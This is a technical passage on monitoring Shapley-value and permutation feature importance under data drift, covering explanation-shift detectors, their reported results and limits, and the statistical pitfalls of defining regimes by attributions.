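iSAGE can also draw replacements that fit the sample's other inputs. For every input, it grows a decision tree that predicts the input from the others, and keeps a separate reservoir in each leaf. In a version of the loan data, applicants who earn more than 75,000 receive no commission. Commission scored clearly above zero with ordinary replacements and close to zero with conditional ones, so an analyst still has to choose a removal method when she follows a ranking over time.

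Some methods track quantities other than importance. *iPDP* (2023) smooths the curve relating one input's value to the prediction, which can show that the input's effect has changed direction. According to *Closed-Form Predicate-Level Shapley Attribution for Sliding-Window Aggregates* (2026), DeltaSHAP (2025) attributes changes in a prediction over time, for example in patient monitoring.

Drift doesn't always change the ranking. *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026) describes an industrial model of flue gas that the researchers updated repeatedly as both the inputs and their relation to the target drifted. The SHAP scores varied in size between updates, but their order stayed nearly the same, with the outlet temperature of the secondary air in first place.

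### Monitoring without the target

iPFI and iSAGE need the true target for every sample. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, so its analysts can only monitor inputs, predictions and output-based attributions in the meantime.

Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation Shift*, proposed comparing a model's Shapley values on old and new data. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, turned this into a detector:

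1. Train the model and set aside some old data that it hasn't seen.
2. Compute the Shapley values of its predictions for these old samples and for the new ones.
3. Train a second model, a classifier, to tell old samples from new ones by their Shapley values alone.
4. Measure the classifier's AUC on samples that it wasn't trained on.
5. If the AUC is clearly above 0.5, use the classifier's weights to see which inputs' attributions have changed.

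The paper's main example has two inputs, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target Y = X₁ × X₂ plus a little noise. In the old data the inputs are independent. In the new data their correlation is 0.2, but each input's own distribution is unchanged. With 50,000 samples from each period, a test on each input separately detected no difference, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.60. The same test on the Shapley values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

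The Shapley formula explains this result. If X₂ is missing, the average prediction is X₁ times the old mean of X₂, which is 0. Knowing X₁ alone therefore adds nothing, and the same is true of X₂. All the credit comes from knowing both, so each input gets half the product:

φ₁ = φ₂ = X₁X₂ / 2

The average of X₁X₂ equals the correlation, so the average Shapley value rises from 0 to 0.1. With 50,000 samples in each group, this increase is about 32 standard errors. The tiny p-values are therefore due more to the large samples than to the size of the change.

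Each Shapley value here is half the prediction, so comparing the predictions would have shown the change just as well. The ranking hasn't changed, because the two inputs are tied in both the old and new data. Shuffling either one raises the squared error by 2 in the old data and 2.08 in the new.

Shapley values are more informative than predictions when changes in the inputs cancel out. Suppose Y = X₁ + X₂, with X₁ between 0 and 1 and X₂ between 1 and 2, and the two ranges then swap. The predictions have the same distribution as before, but X₁ now raises them and X₂ lowers them. Shapley values also prevent some false alarms, because an input the model doesn't use gets a value of zero however much its readings drift.

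### Results of the 2025 studies

The journal version, *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025), keeps this design and reports that the detector is more sensitive to changes in model behaviour than monitors of inputs or predictions. Mougan's doctoral thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025), gives detailed comparisons. In one experiment, he added a third input to the product example and gradually raised the correlation between the first two. In another, he trained a model on one ethnic group in US income data and gradually raised the share of a second group in the new data. The table shows the correlation between each alarm signal and the size of the change.

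| What the monitor compares | Correlated inputs | New group |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, with a classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, by the distance between distributions | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, with a classifier | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Inputs, with a classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Inputs, one at a time | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Order of the inputs by importance | 0.52 | 0.81 |

Comparing Shapley values worked well in both experiments, but comparing predictions worked almost as well. For the new group, a simple test of each input was at least as good. The low value of 0.18 may be due to the type of classifier. The classifier for the Shapley values was a logistic regression, which detects changes in averages. If the classifier for the inputs was also a logistic regression, it would have missed a change in correlation that doesn't change the averages. A more flexible classifier might have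 found it.

The last row matters most for rankings. A monitor that compares only the order of the inputs was a less reliable alarm because it misses changes in the size of the attributions. As the product example showed, an alarm based on Shapley values can go off even when the order hasn't changed.

Mougan Navarro also trained models on Californian census data from 2014 and applied them to each US state in 2018. For income, California itself had changed least and Puerto Rico differed most, mainly in the attributions for place of birth. For commuting time, Kansas differed most. The size of the measured difference depends on the types of model and classifier as well as the data. When he repeated one test on the income data with seven types of model and six types of classifier, the AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.63.

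Results were less favourable on network traffic, where Nugraha and Bauschert's *E2D2* monitored the attributions of an intrusion detector on five datasets with four kinds of drift. The best configuration had an F1 score of 0.848, compared with 0.868 for a drift detector that used only the inputs. F1 balances missed drifts against false alarms. The two methods gave false alarms in 30% and 25% of the windows without drift, respectively. The main benefit of using attributions was a short explanation, since one or two inputs accounted for 88% to 93% of the measured shift.

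### What an alarm cannot settle

Like other output-based scores, the Shapley values of a fixed model's predictions can't reveal a change that affects only the target. If scale in the pipes lowers the steam output at the same temperature, pressure and flow, the boiler model's error rises while every attribution stays the same.

The 2022 paper presented explanation shift as an indicator of falling performance. In one of its examples, the target changes from X₁²X₂ to X₁X₂², and the Shapley values differ only because the researchers trained a second model on the new targets. The 2023 version states that the method can't detect such a change without labels or predict a loss of accuracy.

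Attributions can also change while accuracy stays the same. This happens in the example with exchanged ranges if the model is exactly Y = X₁ + X₂. Tahvildari describes the same pattern in a pilot study of a random forest on credit data. Distinguishing between the two columns below requires the true targets.

| | Error unchanged | Error higher |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions unchanged | No sign of drift | The relation with the target has changed |
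| Attributions changed | The model still works on the new inputs | The model fails on the new inputs, or the relation has changed too |

*Entropic Projection Alignment* estimates accuracy on unlabeled new data by reweighting old samples until selected averages match those of the new data. But the targets still come from the old samples, so the estimate can be badly wrong if the relation between inputs and targets has changed. It is safer to obtain true targets for a small random sample at regular intervals, even when there is no alarm, and compute the error and the loss-based scores from those.

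### Finding regimes in the data

Attributions can also help find regimes that nobody has labelled. The engineer computes every input's attribution for each hour, then uses a clustering algorithm to group hours with similar attributions. Alternatively, she fits a decision tree that splits the hours by load, date or fuel so that attributions are similar within each branch. If the targets are available, she can use loss increases instead and also find regimes that differ only in how the inputs relate to the target.

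Grouping the hours by which reading affects the prediction works best for models that switch between inputs. For the earlier model, which follows the smaller of the fuel and water supplies, this separates the hours when fuel is the smaller supply from those when water is.

In a linear model with independent inputs, an input's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its reading and its mean. Clustering the Shapley values therefore mostly separates high readings from low ones, although the model treats both the same way. Many clustering algorithms also return as many groups as the analyst asks for, even if the data contain only one regime.

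The greatest danger is defining the groups by their attributions and then using the same attributions to show that they differ. Suppose instruments A and B are independent, each with a weight of 1 and a variance of 1, and there is only one regime. For each hour, an engineer replaces each reading with that instrument's mean and records the squared change in the output. If she puts the hours in which A has the larger effect in one group and the rest in another, A will rank first in one group and B in the other, even though the regime never changed.

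| Hours | Average effect of A | Average effect of B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 |
| A has the larger effect | 1.64 | 0.36 |
| B has the larger effect | 0.36 | 1.64 |

The ranking reverses between the groups because of the rule she used to sort the hours, which produces this reversal in any data. The difference would be highly significant in a test that shuffles the group labels. Fresh data wouldn't help if she sorted them by the same rule.

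Nugraha and Bauschert had a related problem when they split traffic by the intrusion detector's own anomaly score. Monitoring only the suspicious samples worked worst, probably because drift changed the scores that defined the group. The choice of samples affected F1 by 0.130 on average, more than the choice of model or attribution method. They chose the best of 48 configurations using the same streams on which they reported its performance, so the reported 0.848 is probably somewhat too high.

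A sounder procedure separates the search for regimes from the test:

1. Divide the record into uninterrupted blocks of time and use half of them to look for groups.
2. Describe the groups by a rule that doesn't use the attributions or the readings under comparison, such as "load above 70%" or "after the change of fuel".
3. Fix the rule and apply it to the other blocks.
4. Compute the rankings there and test the difference by shuffling the labels of whole blocks.

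If A and B are equally important whatever the load, both will score about 1 in each group.
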